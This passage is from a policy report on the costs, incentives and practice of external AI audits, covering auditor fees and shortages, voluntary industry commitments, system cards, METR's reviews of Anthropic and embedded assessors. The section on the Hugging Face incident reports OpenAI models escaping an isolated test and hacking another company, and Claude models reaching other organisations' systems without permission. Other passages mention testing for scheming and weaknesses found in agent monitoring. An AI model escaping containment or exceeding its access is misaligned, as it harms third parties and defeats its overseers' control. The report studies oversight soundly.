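Most published prices are for checks much narrower than an audit of a frontier developer. *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (Langley, 2026) gives prices for audits of hiring tools, and Langley's firm sells these audits to employers in New York City. *ISO 42001* (Schellman, 2025) covers the cost of certifying how an organisation manages AI. *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (BSI, 2025) lists prices for the EU's external assessments. BSI, a British standards body, issued the list before it had official permission to carry out the assessments. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (The Future Society, 2023) estimates the cost of evaluating general-purpose models under the strictest draft of the EU's AI Act then being negotiated.

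| Check | Who would pay | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit under New York City's Local Law 144 (in force) | Employers that use automated hiring tools | From $1,500 to $2,000 for one tool; often five figures for complex jobs | Langley |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate (voluntary) | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Between the $20,000s and the $40,000s in the first year, then $13,000 to $20,000 or more in each of the next two | Schellman |
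| EU assessment by an outside body (not yet applicable) | Providers of some biometric systems | €6,535 to apply, €2,390 a day to assess quality management, and at least three days at €4,356 to assess the system's documentation | BSI |
| External evaluation of a general-purpose model (estimate for a draft law) | Developers of the largest models | €101,162 to €410,201 per model | The Future Society |

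The Future Society, which was arguing for stricter rules, estimated that an external evaluation would cost 0.02 per cent of a total investment of about €2 billion for a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American laws. It consulted experts and borrowed figures from other regulated industries, because academics and non-profits were doing the evaluations and there was no real market price.

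That figure covers tests of one model, and an audit of the whole company would cost more. METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000 in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider article. Ten people on that salary would cost about $2.5 million over six months. This is only a rough guide to the price of a thorough audit, but a company that spends billions on a model could afford several times as much.

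Official forecasts of audit prices may be too low. In 2021, the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* estimated that verifying one AI application's compliance would cost €3,000 to €7,500, and that auditing a company's quality management system would cost €1,000 to €2,000 a day. BSI charges a higher day rate for quality management audits, and at least €13,068 to review documentation. Inflation and changes to the law explain some of the difference. A small company that needed five days on quality management and the minimum three days on documentation would pay BSI about €29,000 in the first year, after a 15 per cent discount for its size.

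Preparing for an audit can cost far more than the audit fee. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by CEPS, the think tank that led the Commission's cost study, estimates that a completely new quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. A company that already has such a system avoids most of this. The expense also comes from the EU's quality management requirement, which applies to high-risk systems whether or not an outsider checks them.

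People who quote these figures often confuse the two kinds of cost or apply the figures too widely. The Centre for Data Innovation, another think tank, used the CEPS study to claim that the AI Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion. CEPS replied that its estimate of 17 per cent in extra costs applied only to high-risk systems, perhaps a tenth of the total, and only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) separates the two costs more clearly, putting compliance at up to 4 or 5 per cent of investment in high-risk AI and verification at another 2 to 5 per cent.

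### Costs that are not on the invoice

An audit takes up the time of the developer's own staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors mainly need access to people. He says that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Engineers who explain their work to an auditor have less time to build the next model. The Future Society also assumed that a developer would put five extra people on internal evaluations for at least three months. For the largest models, it expected this to cost €644,042, more than the external evaluation.

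Auditors who run a model many thousands of times also use computing power that could otherwise serve customers. Secure access adds the cost of supervised rooms, locked-down computers and staff to check what leaves the building. A developer can reuse a secure room, so secure access should cost the most for the first audit.

Delay could cost much more than any of these. If a new model would bring in, say, an extra $3 million a day, waiting two weeks for an auditor would postpone $42 million of revenue. Most of it would still arrive later, unless customers went to a rival in the meantime. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a survey on Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, in which approval took six months to a year on average. A developer that releases several models a year could not wait that long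 for each one.

If an audit finds a flaw, the developer has to pay to fix it or decide to leave it unfixed. The audit also leaves a written record of what the developer knew. SOMA, a company that sells bias audits for $9,000, warns employers that people suing them for discrimination can use any failure they disclose. A company that knew about a flaw and did nothing may do worse in court than one that never looked for it, so developers have a reason to avoid audits.

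New York's hiring law suggests that the fee is rarely the main reason employers skip an audit. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), so two days of maximum fines would cost more than the cheapest audit. An employer without one may think the law doesn't cover its software, expect not to be caught, or fear what the auditor would find.

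### The shortage of auditors

Money alone will not produce more auditors quickly. METR had 35 staff in August 2026, and its founder, Beth Barnes, wanted many times that number. According to 金融界, she could raise the money but could not find the people. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes plans for six METR employees, about a sixth of its workforce, to work inside Anthropic with access similar to a staff member's.

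Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, since nobody else could judge that role's work. By that standard, audit teams would need people with skills that frontier developers are also trying to hire for.

Demand for external auditors is also growing. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have voluntarily agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. A Massachusetts bill, which legislators were still negotiating in November, would require a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. If six developers had to comply, each with one model, and each audit or evaluation took ten people three months, the 24 jobs a year would need 60 full-time auditors, nearly twice METR's staff.

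Many companies offer to check AI. The UK government counted 524 in Britain's AI assurance market, which employs an estimated 12,500 people, although independent third-party firms make up a fairly small part of it. These firms reported difficulty finding people who combine technical, legal and governance skills. The government also called the quality of services unclear, and cited research suggesting that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measurements that could cause harm. CertBetter's *How Much Does ISO 42001 Certification Cost Compared to ISO 27001?* describes similar problems in certification, where qualified practitioners are few and certifiers are still building their own competence.

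Simple audits are easier to supply. Bias Audit USA, Langley's firm, cites a study that found three companies had produced more than half of New York's published bias audits, but small firms and individuals did much of the rest. They can sell an audit for under $2,000 because they repeat the same narrow task for each client. An auditor who has to examine a frontier developer's security, testing and management cannot standardise the work this way.

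When experts are scarce, the good ones can charge more and turn work away. A developer facing a legal deadline may then hire whoever is free, and an overworked auditor may read the test reports without rerunning the tests. A sudden mandate could therefore raise prices and lower quality. Regulatory delays make this worse. The European Commission warned in 2025 that missing standards and the late appointment of assessment bodies could significantly increase the cost of complying with the AI Act, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists the same bottlenecks.

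Few people will train as AI auditors if companies never have to hire them. A mandate that takes effect a few years after it becomes law gives people a reason to train and time to do it. Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, told Irwin they were working on a bill that would have the government do some audits until there were enough private auditors.

### An audit that only society wants

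A hypothetical example shows how a developer can skip an audit that would be well worth having. The audit costs $2 million and has a 10 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw, which the developer could repair for $50 million. Without the repair, the flaw would cost the developer $60 million in compensation and lost business, and would cost society $500 million in total, including the developer's loss.

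Finding and repairing a flaw would save the developer $10 million. With a 10 per cent chance of finding one, the developer expects to gain 0.1 × (60 − 50) = $1 million from an audit. That is less than the fee, so it skips the audit. Society's expected gain would be 0.1 × (500 − 50) = $45 million before the fee.

| | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0.1 × 60 = $6 million | 0.1 × 500 = $50 million |
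| Audit, with a repair if needed | 2 + (0.1 × 50) = $7 million | 2 + (0.1 × 50) = $7 million |

If the developer were sure to be fined $1 million for skipping the audit, skipping it would cost $7 million instead of $6 million. That is the same as the cost of auditing, so the developer would have no financial reason to prefer the audit. In Illinois, fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The fine for a first violation could not persuade this developer, even if the state always imposed the maximum. A $3 million fine could, if the developer thought it had more than a one in three chance of paying it.

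Without any law, the developer would choose the audit if the flaw would cost it more than $70 million, since 0.1 × ($70 million − $50 million) equals the $2 million fee. The same threshold applies to society, so if the flaw would do less than $70 million of total damage, the audit would not be worth its fee and a mandate would waste money. A mandate is therefore most useful where much of the harm falls on people other than the developer.

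Requiring an audit doesn't guarantee a repair. If the repair cost $70 million, the developer would accept its own $60 million loss instead, even though the repair would save society $430 million. But the redacted report that developers in Illinois will have to publish could drive away customers and help injured people prove that the developer knew about the flaw. If that raised the developer's loss to $100 million, the developer would pay for the repair.

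The legal exposure from a damaging written finding can make a compulsory audit more effective, but it also discourages voluntary audits. The developer in this version would expect to pay 2 + (0.1 × 70) = $9 million with the audit, compared with $6 million without it.

### Why silence may mean little

Good developers could still have a reason to volunteer for audits: to stand out. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a model in which sellers reveal their quality without being legally required to. Suppose developers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each developer knows its own score and can prove it for free, and customers pay according to the quality they expect. If nobody disclosed a score, customers would assume the average, 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by proving its score. Those still silent would average 25, so those above 25 would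 disclose too, and so on until only the very worst stayed silent and customers could safely assume that any silent developer's quality was poor.

This no longer holds if proof costs money. Suppose proof costs 10, on the same scale as quality. If every developer scoring below *t* stays silent, customers will value the silent ones at their average, *t*/2. A developer scoring exactly *t* gets *t* − 10 by disclosing and *t*/2 by staying silent. The two are equal when *t* is 20, so everyone below 20 stays silent. Customers value them all at 10, whether they would have scored 19 or 1.

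Fewer developers disclose when proof costs more. If proof costs 30, every developer below 60 stays silent, including some who are better than average. If it costs 50 or more, nobody discloses. An AI developer has to weigh delay, staff time and legal risk as well as the fee, so even a good developer may find that an audit is not worth it.

The model also assumes that customers can trust the proof. Without agreed standards, a developer that paid for a thorough audit may be unable to show customers how it differs from a rival's superficial one, and so gets little reward for the extra expense. Developers may not know how good their own products are either, since an audit is one way to find out. When a developer discloses no results, customers cannot tell whether it is hiding a bad one or never did an audit.

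Many customers will not notice when a company says nothing about audits, since someone choosing a chatbot is unlikely to check which companies have had them. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) quotes a proposal from the accounting firm PwC that would require companies to disclose any third-party assurance or explain that they had done no AI accountability work. PwC sells assurance, so it would benefit from such a rule. Still, the rule would make missing audits easier to notice without forcing anyone to hire an auditor. California's SB 53 already has a similar disclosure rule for large frontier developers.

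Disclosure rules also cannot make customers willing to pay for other people's safety, so a developer may still gain nothing from proving that its model is hard to misuse.

### Falling behind rivals

Competition can make an audit more expensive for the developer than for society. Suppose that the audit in the example would also delay a release by two weeks, and that the developer would lose $15 million in profit to a rival during that time. The audit would then cost the developer $17 million for an expected gain of $1 million, so the developer would skip it unless it was sure to be fined more than $16 million for doing so. Society loses much less from the delay, because most of the $15 million goes to the rival.

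If a law required the rival to wait two weeks as well, customers would have little reason to switch. The cost of the audit would fall back to roughly $2 million, and a fine slightly above $1 million would again be enough if it were certain to be imposed. A developer that wants to be careful could therefore consistently support a rule for everyone while refusing to act alone.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made such a proposal on 12 September 2026, when he urged the whole industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. Krywko reports that he wanted outside evaluators to work inside frontier companies so that others could verify the slowdown. Each company would have less to fear from slowing down if it could check that its competitors had done the same.

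Developers that a common rule doesn't cover, such as those abroad or below a law's revenue threshold, could still use the delay to catch up. A voluntary agreement with a shared deadline also reduces the disadvantage of acting alone, but a company that quietly breaks it gains an advantage over those that keep it. The argument applies mainly to audits that have to come before a release, so it gives little support to the Illinois law, which doesn't require any developer to delay a release.

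A rule that applies to every developer can also create a new disadvantage for small businesses. Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, three groups critical of large technology companies, warned in a 2023 paper quoted by NTIA that regulation relying mainly on audits tends to strengthen industry leaders and overburden small businesses. Industry associations share the concern about small businesses, although the three groups want stricter regulation.

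### Lawsuits, insurers and buyers

Liability could close the gap between what a flaw costs the developer and what it costs everyone. In the example, the audit would pay for itself if courts raised the developer's expected loss from $60 million to more than $70 million, far less than the full $500 million of harm. But injured people have to prove that the system caused their injuries, and a company whose assets are worth $60 million cannot pay $70 million. Lawsuits are therefore most likely to encourage audits at rich companies whose products, such as hiring tools that reject qualified applicants, cause harm that is easy to trace.

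Insurance cannot encourage audits much more than the liability behind it does. Suppose an insurer agreed to cover $40 million of the developer's $60 million loss. The developer would then have even less reason to pay for the audit or the repair, unless the insurer made them a condition of the policy. But the insurer and the developer would still lose only $60 million between them, so spending $2 million to gain an expected $1 million would leave them worse off together. An insurer might find audits worthwhile if it could get them more cheaply, or if courts started awarding larger damages.

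Large buyers have more direct influence. For an audit to be worthwhile, the developer in the example would need only slightly more than $1 million in extra profit from customers who insist on one. According to Schellman, some industries have begun adding ISO/IEC 42001 requirements to the security questionnaires they send suppliers, and Microsoft has been updating its rules for suppliers that use AI. A supplier can meet such requirements fairly cheaply. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, estimates that certification in Britain, including preparation, costs £8,000 to £15,000 for organisations with up to 50 staff and £30,000 to £50,000 or more for those with over 250.

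However, buyers do not always want an outside assessment. According to Pinsent Masons, the UK government planned to make a free self-assessment tool for AI management part of its purchasing rules. The tool might improve how suppliers manage AI, but they would still be checking themselves.

Reputation also gives developers a reason to avoid failures, but a weaker reason to pay for audits. The European Commission expected small companies to gain more than large ones from greater trust in AI, because large companies can also rely on their brands. A famous developer may therefore need an auditor's approval less than an unknown one, even if its failures would affect far more people. But a scandal at one company can make customers wary of the whole industry, so a famous developer still has some reason to want its rivals to be audited.

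## What developers have done without a mandate

Since 2023, AI developers have repeatedly promised governments that they will test their models and let outsiders help. No law enforced these promises when developers made them, so the developers' later conduct gives some idea of how much checking they do voluntarily.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the first commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to internal and external red-teaming, covering misuse, risks to society and threats to national security. Commitments in the July text that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then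 available, so a company could release a weaker model without outside testing and still comply.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the 16 companies had done what they promised. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses external red-teaming, and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence of each. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent, whereas random scoring would have produced agreement on about half. The whole team discussed the disagreements.

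The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent.

Even the overall average of 53 per cent is generous, because it includes a commitment to mark AI-generated images and audio. The companies averaged 92 per cent on that commitment, but half of them received full marks without developing models that produce either. Without it, the overall average would be about 47 per cent.

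Companies did worse on several promises that would have exposed them to outside scrutiny. They averaged 34 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and half of them scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only companies with public evidence of red-teaming for every risk the commitment listed.

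Protection of model weights had the lowest average, 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. (A passage in the paper gives 22.9 per cent, but that cannot be right. The other five companies each scored two-thirds at most, so the average could not exceed 21 per cent.)

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public proof. Only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting, so a company could keep the others without disclosing it and get no credit. It might have good reason to keep security measures private, since describing a defence in detail can help an attacker. The scoring could also err in a company's favour, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when the company also acted against them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents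 the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything. The first companies to sign scored higher than the later ones, but they may have been testing their models already and had little to lose by promising to continue. The study did find that, 17 months after the first companies signed, the average signatory had published evidence for only about half of what it had promised. The White House had set up no way to monitor the rest.

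### The Seoul commitments and two indices

The 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024 each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks. They also promised to explain whether and how outsiders help assess those risks and check that the company follows its framework. Both the commitments and California's SB 53 still let a company comply by explaining that outsiders play no part.

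There is less evidence on the Seoul promises. In December 2025, METR published a comparison of developers' safety policies, listing the components they share. Such a comparison can show that developers have written policies and what those policies contain, but checking whether staff follow them requires access to the company.

Two indices score developers more regularly. One, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, rates them on 100 indicators, which Wang and colleagues explain range from the resources used to build a model to its effects on society. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the 2025 edition also changed some indicators and added companies. Because the index measures openness, a developer that published a full account of careless testing could still score well.

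The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, produces an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades developers on their conduct. No company got better than a C+ in either of the 2025 editions. The institute also asks developers in a questionnaire whether they commissioned external tests before releasing a model, who did the tests and which risks they covered. The questions are useful, but the answers are self-reported. OpenAI answered yes for its o3 model and named the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and a company called Pattern Labs as the testers.

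### What system cards disclose

A system card is a document that a developer writes and publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Readers who look there for evidence of an outside check rely on the developer's own account. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it includes external testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decides which findings are relevant.

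To judge an external test, a reader needs to know which version of the model was tested. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints (versions saved during development) since the launch of GPT-4. For o3, it gave testers early checkpoints and final release candidates. Test results can differ widely between versions. Suppose outsiders found that an early checkpoint of the chatbot in the earlier example gave usable nerve agent instructions in 2 per cent of attempts, and the developer then trained it for another month. The released model might do so in 0.1 per cent of attempts or in 10 per cent, and readers could not tell which from the published 2 per cent.

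The timing of external tests also varies. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, METR and Apollo Research did their testing after the text version was public. Tests done that late can still inform users, but they cannot prevent the release.

How much time testers have affects what they find. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. Someone with three days might have found none, which would have made Anthropic's defences look better.

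Developers differ in how far they let testers choose their own methods. OpenAI describes its work with independent laboratories as open-ended, and says outside teams use their own methods to reach a conclusion about a particular ability. For GPT-5, they examined abilities including deception, working alone for long periods, planning laboratory experiments and offensive hacking. Letting testers design the tests makes it harder for a developer to arrange an easy one, but the developer still picks the testers and the abilities they examine.

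Readers can check a system card more easily if the testers publish their own account. On its *Scheming research* page, Apollo Research lists the assessments it contributed to system cards. One of them, dated 9 July 2026, covers OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo tested the model for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (secretly pursuing its own goal). It also compared the model with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints.

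System cards are also limited because they accompany models the public can use. A developer may run a more capable model internally for months without publishing a card. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study meant to fill this gap, which examined the risk that AI agents used inside AI companies might act against those companies' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before answering. The companies approved what METR could disclose, but METR stated that they had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

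All four had agreed to take part, so the pilot gives no information about how a reluctant developer would have treated METR.

### Two reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic include both an unusually open one and one that Anthropic narrowed severely.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models. METR reviewed the section on the risk of a catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automated research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read a version with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one, as well as a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

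METR then published two versions of its review, the original and an update that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. Both versions include an appendix on how METR worked and how the versions differ (METR, 2026). METR promised a further update if Anthropic's final changes materially affected its opinions. It also tried to mark where its conclusions relied on evidence the public could not see.

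This is good practice because readers can follow what happened. Anthropic made an argument, an outsider with extra evidence criticised it, and both the original and revised criticisms stayed public. A company that wanted to appear flawless would have preferred to settle the criticisms privately and publish only the final version. The review was still narrow, since it covered one section of a report Anthropic wrote.

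The later review is harder to judge. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a summary on an AI news site, reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and that METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

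METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

The public cannot check much of the reasoning behind these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since faster progress elsewhere could increase the danger METR was studying. But a company protecting an ordinary commercial secret would give the same reason, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

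METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used these rights to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that the public argument is incomplete and roughly where the gaps are. Without those rights, METR might have had to publish a report that looked complete despite the missing evidence.

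The review also let readers check one of Anthropic's own statements. In August, Anthropic published a report stating that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The estimate was too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public wording was accurate about the central estimate but sounded more certain than Anthropic was.

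### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an external evaluator with ongoing access inside a developer, similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving this kind of access to a team of six METR employees. It compared the team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, although banks cannot refuse their examiners.

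Anthropic said it wants evaluators with expertise in testing advanced models, including knowledge of how tests can go wrong, for instance when a model pretends to share its developer's aims. It also wants them to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate or depending on it financially. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face. These other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

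OpenAI announced a similar scheme in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them | Each assessor publishes independently |
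| Control over the text | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Legal duty to continue | None | None |

On paper, Anthropic gives METR broader access than OpenAI gives its assessors. OpenAI has given access to more organisations, so they are less likely to all miss the same problem. A request to delay publication could matter a great deal if it held back a damaging report until after a launch.

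The effect of promising narrow redactions also depends on what "narrow" means. For the November report on research speed, METR worked under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR began that work two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so later reports may have fewer redactions. Until one appears, it is unclear how much difference the promise makes.

The access is far better than most outside evaluators had at the start of 2026. An assessor who works in the building for months can learn whom to ask and notice when a document is missing, which is difficult for a visitor with a list of agreed questions. But Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that the arrangement has also raised questions about independent oversight and transparency. METR refuses payment, but people who share an office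 every day can still start to think alike, which is the "monoculture" that worries Kalkar and colleagues.

The developer also controls whether the arrangement continues. No law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to keep its assessors, so unless a contract prevents it, either company could let an agreement lapse after an unwelcome report. Doing so would attract attention and embarrass the company, which gives assessors some protection, but less against changes that are harder to notice, such as the company answering their questions more slowly or inviting them to fewer meetings.

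### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked another company. The incident shows that a developer's internal controls can fail and that the public then depends heavily on the companies involved to explain what happened.

Hugging Face revealed on 16 July that a system of autonomous AI agents had attacked it and gained access to internal datasets and credentials. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Broke Loose and Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's own AI detected the intrusion. The company's co-founder, Clement Delangue, suspected that such a sophisticated agent came from a leading AI developer, according to the German broadcaster DW. By 21 July, OpenAI had acknowledged that its models were responsible and had been running in what it intended to be an isolated internal test.

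OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which Apollo Research had assessed for its system card. An external test of a released model gives little protection against an unreleased one, and measuring a model's tendency to deceive doesn't show whether its test environment can contain it. An auditor would have had to examine OpenAI's test environment to find the weakness.

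OpenAI's report describes how the company detected and investigated the unexpected behaviour. The company concluded that measures to prevent, detect and limit an attack must be robust and independent of one another, so that a single failure does not defeat them all. An internal audit unit with the necessary technical skill could check whether safeguards meet this standard before an accident happens.

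The public heard about the attack from Hugging Face before it heard from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that, earlier in the week of its admission, OpenAI had disclosed that the internal model also escaped its restricted environment during other tests, without entering another company's systems. OpenAI did not say when those escapes happened. The dates would help outsiders judge its internal controls, because escapes before the attack would mean the company had a warning, and escapes after it would mean its first repairs did not work.

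Other developers besides OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had also disclosed an incident. These companies deserve credit for publishing such accounts. However, outsiders cannot tell how many similar incidents went undetected or unreported, so the number of disclosures is a poor measure of which developer is safest.

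### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment whose title uses the administration's preferred term for AI. It is two pages long, and one of those pages is for signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

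The companies agreed to set up four "layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as they should, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
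2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other layers, receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

This resembles the Three Lines Model with external auditors added, and it should give boards better information if the companies carry it out properly. One weakness in the design is that the second layer both checks the controls and makes sure the company repairs them, so the team may end up judging its own repairs. Internal auditors normally avoid this by leaving repairs to managers.

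The external layer depends on details that the Accord does not specify: who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, how often assessments must take place and what the auditor may see. Because the Accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", a company can count an organisation such as METR, which does not consider itself an auditor. Anthropic mentioned the Accord when it announced METR's new access. But METR's November report measured the speed of Anthropic's research, while an assessment for the Accord would have to determine whether the company's controls work.

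Under the Accord, auditors check whether controls are "operating as intended", according to Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). The developer decides what the controls are intended to do, so it sets the standard for its own audit. The Illinois law has the same weakness, but it will at least require the developer to publish a version of the auditor's report. Under the Accord, auditors report to a committee of the board, and the companies did not promise to publish anything.

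On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that the six companies would form their internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported. This order is awkward because the companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. A company that wanted an undemanding audit could agree to a narrow contract in December and point out in February that the standards came later. A more careful company could write into the contract that the auditor will apply the standards once they exist.

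The Accord creates no legal duties. According to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms similarly: carry on, be optimistic and "police yourselves". The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

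The Accord's central promise is easier to check than the commitments of 2023, because it will be clear by January whether each company has named an external auditor. But whether the auditors do a thorough job will be as hard to verify as most of the 2023 promises were, unless the companies publish the results. Wang and colleagues recommended publishing results for future commitments, with a report after six months on what each company had done.

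### Tests for the federal government

Developers have also been submitting models to the US government before release. The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, recorded in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for classified tests of AI models and a clearing house for information on AI and cybersecurity. It also led to a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones available.

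According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank often critical of Trump, the administration completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. On 9 September, a group of policy advocates asked the president to release it. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to new models. Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, but it does not justify keeping the scheme's rules secret, such as which models it covers and what happens when one fails.

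The scheme may also not be fully voluntary. DW reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July after delaying it at the government's request. In June, the administration had applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. Other developers may not feel free to refuse a test after seeing this happen to a rival.

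Government testers can therefore get cooperation that private auditors cannot, and officials have shown that they can delay a release, which neither METR nor the Illinois auditor has the power to do. But customers, investors and other developers learn almost nothing from a test whose criteria and results are both secret. The public cannot know whether OpenAI fixed a serious flaw in GPT-5.6 during the delay, or whether the testers missed one.

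## Evidence from hiring software, online platforms, pollution and aviation

No law has yet forced a frontier developer to undergo an external audit, so evidence on how such a law might work comes from other fields. Governments have required audits of hiring software, online platforms, factories and company accounts. In the United States, they have also let companies check their own pollution and aircraft safety.

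### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which the tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a job with 100 male and 100 female applicants. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores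 above the median.

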